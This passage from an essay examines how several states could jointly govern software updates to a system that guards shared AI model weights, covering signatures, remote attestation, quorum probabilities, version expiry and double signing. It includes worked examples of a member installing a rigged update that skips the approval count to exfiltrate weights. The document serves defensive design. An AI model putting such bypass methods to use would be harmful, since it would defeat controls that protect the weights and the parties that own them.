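# Approving Software Updates to a Multinational AI Weight-Control System

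## Why control of updates is control of the weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set by training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, or train it further to remove its safeguards. A multinational weight-control system would let several member states hold one set of weights in common. The weights would be stored encrypted on machines in several countries, and software on those machines would decrypt them only for uses the members had agreed on. That software will need updates to fix security holes and to apply new rules the members agree on. A member that could approve updates alone could install a version that no longer enforces the rules.

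States might want such a system because most of them cannot afford a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to train one together. It estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and projects that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. A government that has paid a fifth of such costs will want a say in what happens to the model and some assurance that no partner can take it for itself.

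### The parts of the lock

In this example, five members, A to E, jointly own a model. Encrypted copies of its weights are stored on 1,000 machines at five sites, one on each member's territory. The members have agreed on a policy, a set of rules for using the weights. Its strictest rule is that four of the five members must approve any copying of the weights out of the system. Enforcement software on every machine carries out the policy. When it receives a request to copy the weights out, it counts the approvals and does nothing if there are fewer than four.

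Encrypted weights are useless without the decryption key, so the members' security depends on which machines can get the key and what software they are running when they get it. A few standard tools control both.

A *hash* is a short number that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Five governments can therefore check that they hold the same program by reading 64 characters to each other over the telephone.

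A *digital signature* ties a file's hash to whoever approved it. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the hash, and shares a matching public key so that others can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this file, but not that the file is harmless or that only the rightful signer has the key.

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a program that machines can run but people mostly can't read. With a *reproducible build*, everyone who compiles the same source gets the same program, bit for bit. Each member can therefore read the source, compile it on its own computers, and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the program it was offered.

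When a machine starts, its hardware computes the hash of the software it is loading and stores this hash, called the *measurement*, where that software cannot alter it. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement with a private key inside the chip, so that people in another country can verify which program the machine is running. A machine may receive the decryption key only if its measurement is on the *allow-list*.

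When a machine at C's site restarts, it sends its attestation report to a key service, a small program on protected hardware that holds the decryption key. The key service checks that the report comes from genuine hardware and looks for the measurement on the allow-list. If it finds a match, it sends the key in a form that only that machine can read. If an engineer at the site has altered the enforcement software so that it no longer counts approvals, the altered program has a different hash. The key service then finds no match and does not send the key, so the data on the disk stays unreadable.

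Researchers in both AI agreements and laboratory security have arrived at this principle. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that two countries could use trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor on which such attestation rests, to run only mutually approved code. They doubt that existing AI chips would withstand attack by a well-resourced state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for laboratories that expect attack by the most capable states, keeps weights in isolated "weight enclaves" that run only authorised software. A laboratory can let its own management authorise software, but five governments have to decide who will do so.

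### An update that skips the count

Suppose the members leave that job to A, whose engineers wrote the software, while B, C, D and E keep their votes on copying. The machines install any version that carries A's signature, and the same signature puts the version's measurement on the allow-list. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that consumer devices also typically require only a signature made with the manufacturer's private key to accept new firmware, the low-level software of a device.

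1. A's engineers write version 2 of the enforcement software. It matches version 1 except in one function, which now approves any copy request that comes from A.
2. A compiles version 2 and signs its hash, and the new measurement joins the allow-list.
3. The machines check the signature against A's public key, find it valid and install version 2.
4. The machines restart. Their hardware measures version 2 correctly, and the attestation reports give its true hash.
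5. The key service finds that the reports are genuine and that the measurement is on the allow-list. It releases the decryption key.
6. A asks for a copy. Version 2 decrypts the weights and writes them to A's disk without counting any votes.

A's approval alone is now enough, although the written policy still requires 4 of 5 approvals. Nobody forged a signature or broke a cipher, and every check gave the correct result. The key service adds no protection of its own because it also runs software, and a member that can update it without the others' approval can make it send the key anywhere.

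A needs only a few of the 1,000 machines, and these can all be at its own site, provided that together they can load the full weights. B therefore cannot prevent this by refusing to install version 2 at B's site. The change could also be subtler. Version 2 could still count approvals but accept one extra public key as a member's, or it could contain a memory error that only A's engineers know how to exploit, which would look like an accident if anyone found it. A thief who steals A's signing key has the same power even if A's government is not involved, and so does an employee who can use the key unsupervised.

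Institutions that train models together and run each other's code on their own sensitive data have had a similar worry. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a single central reviewer of such code as a bottleneck and a single point of trust, and prefers having several reviewers sign the code and letting each site decide whose signatures it trusts. That works when each site is guarding its own data, but it would fail for jointly held weights because A's site would choose to trust A.

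B could notice the altered software, because attestation reports from A's site would show a measurement that B had never examined. If A had to publish its source code, B's engineers could also find the altered function. Detection deters a violation that takes months, but copying the weights is much faster. A terabyte crosses a 10-gigabit link in under a quarter of an hour, and no later update can undo the copying. Limits outside the software would help. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* caps the bandwidth out of a weight enclave and requires encrypted physical media for larger transfers. If equipment that took no updates from A enforced the cap, version 2 could not lift it. But the site is on A's territory and A's own staff maintain the cables, so they might be able to bypass that equipment.

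The same fact supports a more serious objection, that a state with machines on its own soil could attack the hardware directly, without needing a dishonest update. If Scher and Thiergart's doubts about existing chips are right, shared approval of updates protects the weights only as well as the hardware does. But a physical attack takes specialists and time and may destroy the device, whereas signing an update takes almost no effort, and the signature works on every machine that accepts it.

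Another line of research tries to avoid keeping complete weights in any one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which each participant holds and processes only a slice of the model, and the slices change over time so that those from different moments do not fit together. Its purpose is commercial, to stop participants in a shared training network from taking the model. If the five members used this scheme, A's machines would never hold enough of the weights to copy the model. But all the members would run the same software, and if A alone could update it everywhere, A could release a version that sent A all the slices from a single moment.

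### Microsoft's warning about operating members

The best documentary evidence for this weakness comes from Microsoft, which makes the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), software that several organisations can use to run a shared service on protected hardware and govern it by vote. The CCF documentation page *Governance* explains that the voting rules are in a script called the constitution. One of its functions checks that a proposal is well formed, another evaluates the members' ballots, and another applies the proposal if it has passed. In a network of four equal members with a strict-majority rule, a proposal takes effect once three have voted for it.

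One of the sample constitutions has an "operating member", which may add and retire machines on the network and allow new versions of the code. The constitution can deny the operating member other powers, such as adding or removing members, or completing a recovery after a catastrophic failure. Microsoft notes that these limits "are weakened by the operators' ability to update the code", because an update could contain changes that let the operator bypass the constitution. It adds that, as long as the code is not updated, the other members could trust that the operating member has not used the powers it was denied. Microsoft mentions work on a service that would mitigate the problem.

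Microsoft is warning about a design and describes no case in which an operator exploited it, but the warning is credible because a vendor has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Microsoft also explains on the same page why anyone would accept the flaw. In the alternative model, the operators are not members and cannot update the code, even to apply security patches. They can propose replacement machines, but the members must vote before those machines join. Microsoft concedes that this may limit and delay the operators' response to failures. Members B to E face the same choice. If A can no longer sign updates alone, the members will wait longer for each patch on a system that foreign intelligence services have strong reason to probe.

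### Rules on chips and custody of weights

As of November 2026, no state has announced a multinational weight-control system. The closest detailed proposals concern AI chips. Three reports from April 2025, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, set out a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes. An attempt to open the enclosure wipes the secret keys. The guarantee processor can prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders, such as that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details. It can also enforce rules, and anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states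 could hold the power to set and update them.

The FlexHEG reports treat the link between updates and rules as obvious. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) refers to "firmware updates, i.e. rule changes", and in its basic configuration every state in a set of approvers must sign each update.

These reports treat custody of weights as one use among many. A FlexHEG device could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. A leading state could then place its model on another state's chips and give that state lasting, private use of it without handing over the weights. That model would still belong to a single developer, whereas A to E own theirs in common and none of them should be able to take it.

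The two purposes also differ in how much failure is tolerable. Aarne and Petrie think an attacker trying to get around norms on AI development would have to compromise a large number of chips, while extracting a powerful model may take only one. A bad rule on chips can also be repaired, because the next update can restore the old one. The FlexHEG arguments about who should sign an update therefore apply to joint custody, but any tolerance for a few compromised devices does not.

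The hardware is also some way off. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027 and outlined a development effort costing $10 million to $100 million. Well over a year later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda that drew on more than 20 experts, still lists a tamper-proof "secure weight module" as something to develop.

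Governments moved towards common oversight of AI in 2026, but hardly towards joint custody of model weights. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that the statement is not binding and creates no agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The signatories want governments to explore an institution that sets standards and enables verification. Such an institution might one day be a natural place to keep an allow-list, but its proponents have not asked for it to hold anyone's weights.

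The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued in November and published by Government.nl, commits its signatories to common risk management and to sharing information about serious incidents, but it is not binding, as Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* The developers that signed, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also accepted some independent testing and agreed to shut systems down when they go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google and Meta.

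The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* describes G7 talks on letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models, partly to build stronger cyber defences. This access would leave the weights with the American developers, and the partners would have no vote on the software that controls the weights.

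## How many members must approve, and what happens when they do not

If A may no longer sign updates alone, the members must choose a quorum, the number k of the n members who must approve a new version before a machine installs it. A low quorum makes it easier for a bad update to pass, while a high quorum makes it more likely that a good update fails because too few members sign. A failed update can leave a security hole open, and the members can lose their weights through that hole just as they can through a dishonest update.

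### Captured signers and missing signers

A member counts as captured here if someone who wants a bad update can get that member's signature on it, for example through a stolen key, a blackmailed official or the member's own government. A member counts as unavailable if it does not sign a good update when the others need its signature, for example because it has lost its key, its reviewers are slow or its government objects.

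Suppose that each of the five members, independently of the others, has a 5 per cent chance of capture and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable. These percentages are illustrative assumptions.

The chance that an attacker has captured exactly i of n members is C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where p is the chance for a single member and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of n. A bad update needs at least k captured members, so its chance of passing is the sum of this expression for every i from k to n. With five members, a quorum of four and p = 0.05, the chance of capturing exactly four is 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95, or 0.0000297, and the chance of capturing all five is 0.05⁵, or 0.0000003. The sum is 0.00003, or 0.003 per cent.

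A good update passes under the same quorum if all five members are available (0.9⁵, or 59.0 per cent) or if exactly one is missing (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 32.8 per cent). It fails in the remaining 8.1 per cent of cases. The same sums for the other quorums give:

| Quorum | Chance that a bad update passes | Chance that a good update fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
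| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

If the members issued an update every month, a quorum of three would fail to approve about one good update in ten years, a quorum of four about one a year, and a quorum of five about five a year. Most of these failures would be temporary. A member whose reviewers were ill could sign the following week, but nobody can retrieve stolen weights, which is a reason to accept more failed updates in exchange for fewer bad ones. However, waiting does not help when a government refuses on principle or a member has lost its key.

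In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body of cryptographers, could not read the result of its own online election because a trustee had permanently lost his portion of the decryption key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) recounts that three trustees each held a portion and all three portions were necessary. The association had to hold the election again, this time requiring only two of the three. According to heise online's *WTF*, it had thought collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. The new rule gave up some protection against collusion, since any two trustees could now decrypt the votes together. The association could at least hold another election, but an update system with a quorum of 5 of 5 and one lost key could never approve another update, not even one that replaced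 the lost key.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has published a similar calculation for "rollups", networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and report the results back to it. Software called a proof system checks those results, and a security council can overrule the software if it has a bug. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, gives each council member an independent 10 per cent chance of "breaking", and assumes that a broken member both signs wrong things and fails to sign right ones. Under these assumptions, a council that needs 4 of its 7 members to act fails 0.27 per cent of the time. A council that needs 6 of 8 has enough broken members to force through a wrong answer only 0.002 per cent of the time, but it has too many to correct a bug in the software 3.8 per cent of the time.

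His assumption that a broken member does both kinds of harm also makes sense for governments. An attacker who controls a member's key can sign a bad update or refuse to sign a good one that would close the attacker's way in. If captured members also refuse to sign, and capture and other absences never coincide, each of the five members has a 15 per cent chance of not signing a good update. The failure rate rises to 2.7 per cent for a quorum of three, 16 per cent for four and 56 per cent for five.

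Adding members can improve both columns of the table. With seven members and a quorum of five, an attacker has to capture five governments to pass a bad update, and three missing signatures stop a good one. Under the original assumptions of a 5 per cent chance of capture and a 10 per cent chance of a missing signature for each member, a bad update passes 0.0006 per cent of the time and a good one fails 2.6 per cent of the time, both lower than with 4 of 5. The calculation leaves out the difficulty of getting seven governments to agree on anything, and it assumes that the two new members are independent of the other five.

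### Shared suppliers and allies

Members of a real coalition would have much in common. Buterin warns that his council members may have "common mode failures", in which they collude or an attacker coerces or hacks them all in the same way. A small shared risk is enough to invalidate the figures above.

Suppose B, C and D buy their signing devices from the same company, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker has put a back door in them. The back door would give the attacker three signatures at once. With a quorum of three, the chance that a bad update passes rises from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent. With a quorum of four, the attacker still needs A or E, and the chance rises from 0.003 to 0.1 per cent, more than thirty times as high. With all five signatures required, it rises from 0.00003 to 0.0025 per cent. If all five members used the same device, the chance would be at least 1 per cent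 under any quorum, and requiring more signatures would hardly help.

In March 2022 an attacker stole funds from the Ronin bridge, which carried money between Ethereum and the blockchain of a computer game, Axie Infinity. Fortune (2022) reports that a withdrawal needed the approval of five of nine validators, the computers that held the signing keys. The attacker got into the systems of Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, and controlled four validators that way. The fifth belonged to Axie DAO, the organisation of the game's players. According to Ronin's statement, as republished by ChainCatcher, Axie DAO had once allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the same break-in gave the attacker the fifth signature. If each validator had instead had an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, an attacker would have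 held five of them about once in 30,000 cases.

Ronin's *Back to Building* puts the loss at 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not make a withdrawal. Ronin then raised the quorum from five of the nine validators to eight, which makes theft harder but halts withdrawals if any two validators are missing.

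A weight-control system could fail in a similar way without a break-in. If D and E lack the engineers to examine the enforcement software and sign whatever A's experts recommend, A in effect has three votes. Allies that share intelligence services or depend on one another for defence may also find it hard to refuse each other. It would be prudent for the members to record who supplies, advises and maintains each signer, and to limit the overlap. If no supplier serves k or more members, one compromised supplier cannot pass a bad update. If no supplier serves more than n − k members, the failure of one supplier cannot stop a good update. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the second condition allows each supplier to serve only one member, so all five would need different suppliers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, both conditions allow each supplier to serve up to two members.

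Officials can also sell their signatures, and the price depends on how long the key works. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) analyses collusion among people who share a cryptographic key, including the keys that guard blockchain bridges. Someone who buys the ability to sign with a long-lived key can use it in every later period, while a separate key for each period limits the buyer to that period. Replacing the members' keys often would therefore make bribery less rewarding. However, the paper's model does not cover forged actions that change which actions are possible later. A forged update can install a new list of signers, so an attacker may need the update keys for only one period.

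Absences also come in groups. Suppose D and E are close allies who either both attend or both stay away, with a 10 per cent chance that both are missing. A good update now fails 2.8 per cent of the time under a quorum of three and 12.5 per cent under a quorum of four. Under a quorum of five, the failure rate falls from 41 to 34 per cent because D and E are no longer absent at separate times. An approval process that fails a third of the time is still useless for urgent repairs.

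### Consensus among a few or a supermajority

Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration for AI chips needs every approver's signature, and they have in mind a few major states or blocs as approvers. Their main reason for unanimity is protection against abuse. If each approver can refuse any change, the rules change only when all of them accept that a risk is real, and no group can use an update to pursue its own political goals. They expect smaller states to resent being left out, and suggest that a bloc of them could act as one approver.

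They also warn that agreement takes longer with more approvers, which matters when the technology moves fast, and that the approver most tolerant of risk decides how strict the system can become, since it can refuse every new restriction. For jointly held weights, the effect of this veto depends on the first version of the policy. If that version allows copying too freely, any member that likes it that way can block tighter rules, but if it is strict, any member can block looser ones. Consensus would make the first version very hard to change, so the members should negotiate it with great care.

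The alternative to a veto is a vote in which k of n votes suffice, perhaps with more votes for some members than for others. Aarne and Petrie think this would worry large states, because a large enough majority could write a rule that slows down the type of chip or model that one state mainly uses, or could press a leading developer to share its technology. They expect large states to demand enough votes to block changes on their own, which would bring back the veto. But a majority that can overrule a single state is useful against a state that has become too powerful, and governments might accept this if they did not know which of them it would restrain.

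If an update needs k approvals from n members, the smallest group that can block it has n − k + 1 members, because n − k refusals still leave k approvals if everyone else approves. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one vote short. With a quorum of 4 of 5, n − k is one, but a single refusal leaves four approvals and the update passes, so blocking takes two. The same formula applies to the United Nations Security Council, which has fifteen members. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page that accompanies the handbook The Procedure of the UN Security Council, notes that a resolution can pass with six members voting against it, provided that no permanent member vetoes it. The quorum is therefore nine, n − k is six, and blocking without a veto takes seven votes. Buterin's figure of three for a council of 6 of 8 also matches the formula.

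Miscounting by one vote could matter in a negotiation. Suppose A has two votes, B, C, D and E have one each, and the quorum is four of the six. B, C, D and E can then pass any update without A, because they have four votes between them. A's lawyers might miss this if they subtract four from six and conclude that two votes are enough for a veto. To have a veto, A would need either a quorum of five of six, or a third vote and a quorum of five of seven.

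I think the case for a veto is weaker for a jointly owned model than for rules on large states' own chips, where those states have good reason to want one. A veto over the model's updates can also block repairs. Suppose E discovers a flaw in version 4 that lets it copy the weights unseen, and the others learn of the flaw and write version 5 to fix it. Under 5 of 5, E can keep the flaw open by refusing to sign. Under 4 of 5, another member would have to refuse too. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger for chips, in which a state finds a way around the rules and then withholds its signature so that only its rivals remain bound. Unanimity therefore protects best against a bad update, but it is also the worst rule for replacing a version that is already flawed. The table above understates this drawback because it treats a failed update as a mere delay. Four of five looks like the better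 starting point for five members, as long as they are independent enough that each signature reflects a separate decision.

An outvoted member would still want some protection from the other four. Aarne and Petrie consider rules that limit what future rules may contain, but they doubt that anyone could write a precise, machine-checkable rule that no update may favour or harm a particular state.

### When a version expires

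If the members cannot agree on version 5, the simplest outcome is that version 4 keeps running. That is tolerable if version 4 is sound. But if an old version can keep running, a site can also ignore an update that the members have approved. A's site could wait until the other four had installed a stricter version and keep running under the old rules.

Every version of the software on FlexHEG devices would have an expiry date, and a device that had not installed a newer version by then would lock down. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of a version's lifetime. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only one month, so that early bugs do not linger, and that later versions could last longer once the software is stable. For jointly held weights, locking down would mean that the enforcement software stops decrypting them. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant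 in which the machine periodically needs a new licence, which specifies the oldest version that may still run. The licences can be delivered by any route, so the machines need no internet connection.

The lifetime also sets the longest delay before a new rule applies everywhere. If it is three months, a site could use the old rules for up to three months after the vote. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay but mean more work for the operators and more dates on which something can go wrong. The clock also needs protection, because if a machine measures its lifetime by counting its own computing cycles, an operator can leave it idle and save up running time for later.

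If the members have not approved an update by expiry, all 1,000 machines stop. Under 5 of 5 and the assumptions above, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one signature is missing on any given day, including the last day before expiry. A member could exploit the deadline by refusing to sign until the others gave it something it wanted. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which the refusing state has already found a way around the controls on its own chips, so the shutdown hurts only the others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals for controlling AI chips, says of remote shutdown in general that many states will not accept giving one party such leverage. The survey also finds no prototype of a system in which several parties must sign before a training run can start, and it lists how to handle a signatory who does not respond as an open question.

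Aarne and Petrie propose letting fewer members extend the current version than must approve a new one. The extension moves the expiry date without changing any rules. If five members must sign a new version but three can extend the old one, the chance of a shutdown on a given date falls from 41 to 0.86 per cent. Rollups divide powers in a similar way. L2BEAT, which rates rollups, requires in its *Stage 1 requirements update* that, apart from bugs, nobody can block withdrawals indefinitely or push through a false one without compromising at least 75 per cent of the security council. The same rules allow less than a quarter of the council to act to keep the service running.

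Extending the old version is risky when it is flawed, because members who benefit from the flaw can vote to keep it. Buterin suggests letting any one council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks in an emergency, in case six of the eight members do not sign a fix in time. A similar power would help in a weight-control system, where any member could suspend all copying of the weights for two weeks. The members would have to limit how often one of them could use this power, or repeated pauses would amount to a veto.

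### Signing two versions at once

If a small group can extend a version, a member can also fraudulently keep using an old one. Suppose one signature is enough to extend a version. On 1 March all five members approve version 5, which forbids a kind of retraining that version 4 allowed. E signs version 5 publicly, but secretly signs an extension of version 4 for machines in a building the others do not know about. The extension is valid, so those machines keep running version 4, and they have no way to detect that version 5 exists.

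Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which the members could combine.

1. More approvers must sign an extension. This is simple, but it makes the hostage problem worse again. They point out that with three approvers, a rule that two must sign an extension lets any two of them shut the system down by refusing.

2. The machines prove by remote attestation which version they are running, and have protection against rollback, the reinstallation of an older version. A state can get around this by claiming that some chips went missing in transit. The excuse would be less useful for jointly held weights, because a machine gets the decryption key only after attesting to the key service, so a "lost" machine has no weights to decrypt unless it received them before it vanished.

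3. The members keep their signing keys inside protected devices that number or date every signature and refuse to sign two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The difficulty is proving that no other copy of the key exists. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove that a signature was made by showing it, whereas proving that a member did *not* sign something would probably take evidence from every device that contains its key.

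Choosing suitable signature thresholds gives some protection against double signing without any new hardware. If k of the n members sign the new version and e sign the extension, at least k + e − n of them must have signed both. If updates require 5 of 5 signatures and extensions require one, that minimum is one, so a single dishonest member can carry out the fraud. If extensions require 3 of 5, the minimum is two when updates require 4 of 5 and three when they require 5 of 5. Requiring three signatures for an extension therefore protects fairly well under either update rule, and the chance that too few members are available to extend stays under 1 per cent.

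An extension made in good faith can leave a milder form of the same gap. If three members extend version 4 for three months during a dispute, and everybody agrees on version 5 a week later, version 4 remains valid for most of the three months. Extending by two or three weeks at a time would keep this overlap short.

### A restrictive fallback, and the case for a veto

A device does not have to stop completely when its software expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could revert to a "baseline ruleset", a permanent set of strict rules that allows only work that is too small to be dangerous or that the authorities have approved in advance. They compare it to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take those uses away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a cruder version from a RAND report, in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence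 expires.

A deadlock is much less threatening if there is a baseline to fall back on. Aarne and Petrie think a good baseline might make extensions unnecessary, and that states might then accept being outvoted, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could stay on the baseline. But they doubt that large states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect a baseline to be very hard to build in early versions of the hardware.

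Jointly held weights may suit the idea better than chips do. Chips can perform any computation, and it is hard to sort the dangerous computations from the rest. The enforcement software of a weight-control system handles only a few kinds of request, so the members could agree that after expiry it will still let them query the model but will block all copying and retraining. A member's hospitals or tax offices could then keep using the model while the governments argued.

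But the fallback has to be right the first time. Petrie and Aarne warn that if someone finds a security hole in it, the members cannot patch it without the users' cooperation. A member who knew of such a hole would have a motive to cause a deadlock, which would put every machine on the faulty version. Permanent approval of a model is also risky because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release. Complete lockdown avoids both problems but interrupts service. It may be the safer choice for a model whose theft would be a catastrophe.

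Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite view, that the power to stop everything is a good thing. Advanced AI could affect the whole world, so it may be right that work on it continues only while all the major parties consent. They add that a group able to withhold an extension could use this power to demand a fairer share of the benefits or higher safety standards. In the five-member example, a government that came to think the model was too dangerous could refuse to renew the software, which would have more force than protesting at a meeting.

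States that have vetoes use them. Russia and the Soviet Union have blocked 162 Security Council resolutions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A Security Council veto stops the Council from acting, whereas a veto on renewing expiring software would switch off machines in use. Permanent members can also abstain, which lets a resolution pass without their support. If a machine requires signatures from all five of five members, an undecided member who does not sign blocks the update just as an opposed member does.

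A shutdown would also hurt some members more than others. A member with its own frontier model would lose little, while one that had given up its national programme to join would lose a lot, so the veto would be most useful to the member that needed the joint model least. This is a strong objection to a veto over all operation. Aarne and Petrie suggest a narrower veto that applies to chips for research and development, while chips for deployment fall back to the baseline. The five members could do the same with a single model by letting any one of them stop retraining but not ordinary use.

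## Whether an update needs the same quorum as the policy it enforces

An update needs at least as many approvals as the strictest rule it can change, even if its stated purpose is harmless. If the members required four votes to copy weights but only three to approve updates, three members could use an update to rewrite the copying rule. Asking four governments to sign a two-line repair may still seem excessive, since the members wrote the four-vote rule with copying in mind.

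### The weakest path

Suppose a rule forbids an action unless q members approve it, and any u members can approve an update that changes the rule. If u is smaller than q, those u members can sign a version that requires only u approvals, wait for the machines to install it, and then approve the action themselves. If u is at least q, q members can approve the action without an update. Either way, min(q, u) members are enough to take the action.

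When there are several ways to install updates, a rule is no stronger than the lowest quorum among those that can change it, directly or indirectly. Suppose four members must approve new code, but two members can edit the settings file that records how many approvals new code needs. Those two can lower the requirement to two, install new code and copy the weights. The members can find a rule's real strength by listing every update path, lowering each path's quorum to that of the weakest path able to edit it, and repeating until no quorum changes. Bugs and physical attacks can weaken the rule further.

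Suppose that updates in the running example need three of the five approvals, while copying needs four. A, B and C want to copy the weights, but D and E refuse. A, B and C can install a version that requires only three approvals for copying, much as A did alone in the first example, and then approve the copy themselves. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of capture, as assumed earlier, an attacker is nearly forty times as likely to control at least three members as at least four.

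If the policy lets four of the five members approve copying the weights, requiring all five to sign updates would not make copying any harder than requiring four. It would only make good updates fail more often.

It also matters who the approvers are. If the policy gives A a veto over retraining but any four members can approve updates, B, C, D and E can remove the veto. Every group able to pass an update must therefore include a group that could have approved the action itself. This requirement also applies to the people who hold the keys. If ministers vote on copying but a technical agency in each capital holds the update key, a thief who steals four agency keys can approve an update that permits copying without the ministers' consent.

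One argument for the lower update quorum is that an update takes longer than a vote, so the others can see it coming. Two weeks' notice of a new version would let D and E protest, and the prospect of a scandal might deter A, B and C, but a protest would not stop the installation. If the rules let D and E block the update by objecting together, it passes only when at least one of them agrees or stays silent, which amounts to a quorum of four with silence counted as consent. A machine can check that a signature exists, but it cannot check that nobody has objected, because an operator at A's site could cut the network connection and keep the objection from arriving.

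### One quorum for every update

The simplest arrangement is to require four approvals for every update. The code for this is short enough for every member's engineers to read in full. Petrie and Aarne give a sample routine of about twenty lines that hashes the new firmware, ignores signatures from unknown signers, counts each signer once and accepts the update when it reaches k valid signatures. Members don't have to argue about how to classify each update, and the copying rule keeps its full strength.

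The drawback of a single quorum is that the strictest rule sets the number of signatures for every update. If the members wanted five votes before anyone could hand the weights to a non-member, every security patch would need five signatures as well. Otherwise, fewer than five members could approve an update that removed the rule. Members who choose a single quorum should therefore not write any rule that requires more votes than it does. A ministry that has to approve fifty small repairs a year may also stop reading them, and its signature would then offer little protection against a harmful update.

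### Fewer signatures for smaller changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of update. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change values in a parameter file within a specified range. Many adjustments to a weight-control system would be parameter changes, such as changing the number of queries a member may send each day. It makes sense for three members to approve these changes, provided that the software prevents them from affecting the rules that need four.

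The settings file must not contain anything that the vote-counting code relies on. Petrie and Aarne's sample routine receives the list of authorised signers and the number k as inputs. If the settings file supplied k, three members could set it to one. The ranges and the code that checks values against them also belong in the four-vote tier. So does the program that reads the file, because a malformed file could exploit a memory error in it to run unapproved code.

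Approving a range of values for a setting means approving the loosest one. Suppose a setting limits the data that may leave each site, with a permitted range of 1 to 50 gigabytes an hour. At the lower limit, a thief who has found a hole in the software needs about six weeks to extract a terabyte of weights. At the upper limit, the same theft takes 20 hours. Three members could therefore use the setting to remove most of the time in which the others might notice a theft, even though the setting does not permit copying. Values that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, a cap on daily queries and a cap on answer length together determine how much text a member can collect to train an imitation of the model.

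The program that runs the model has to handle the decrypted weights, so a malicious version could send them out without going through the vote counter. Keeping low-tier changes away from the vote counter is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Changes to any code that can read the decryption key or the decrypted weights also need four votes, unless code in the four-vote tier controls everything that leaves the machine. Engineers will probably want to change the program that runs the model often, to make it faster or to support new hardware, so tiers may save the members fewer signatures than they hope.

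A similar trade-off appears in a proposed treaty on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². These thresholds could change after the treaty took effect. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the proposal favours letting only a few parties modify it, so that it stays responsive. The thresholds for every other state would then depend on agreement between two governments.

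### An operator who patches alone

In Microsoft's framework, the operating member can patch without waiting for a vote, so its update quorum is one. A faster process for urgent patches, requiring two or three signatures instead of four, would add another tier subject to the same bound. If A is the operator and can update any code, then under the 5 per cent assumption a successful attack is more than 1,600 times as likely as with a quorum of four.

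Microsoft notes that members can also always amend the constitution itself under its existing rules. If admitting a new member took all four votes in a four-member network, but amending the constitution took three, three members could amend the admission rule and then admit anyone they liked.

Letting one operator patch alone is acceptable if its patches can reach only software that never handles secrets. Operator A could then maintain the cooling system, the monitoring screens, and the disk and network drivers that carry only encrypted data. A bad patch there could stop the machines at A's site, but it would not reveal the weights as long as the protected hardware keeps the drivers out. A could not repair the enforcement software alone, however, and that software is likely to have the most urgent security holes.

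### Councils that can override the code

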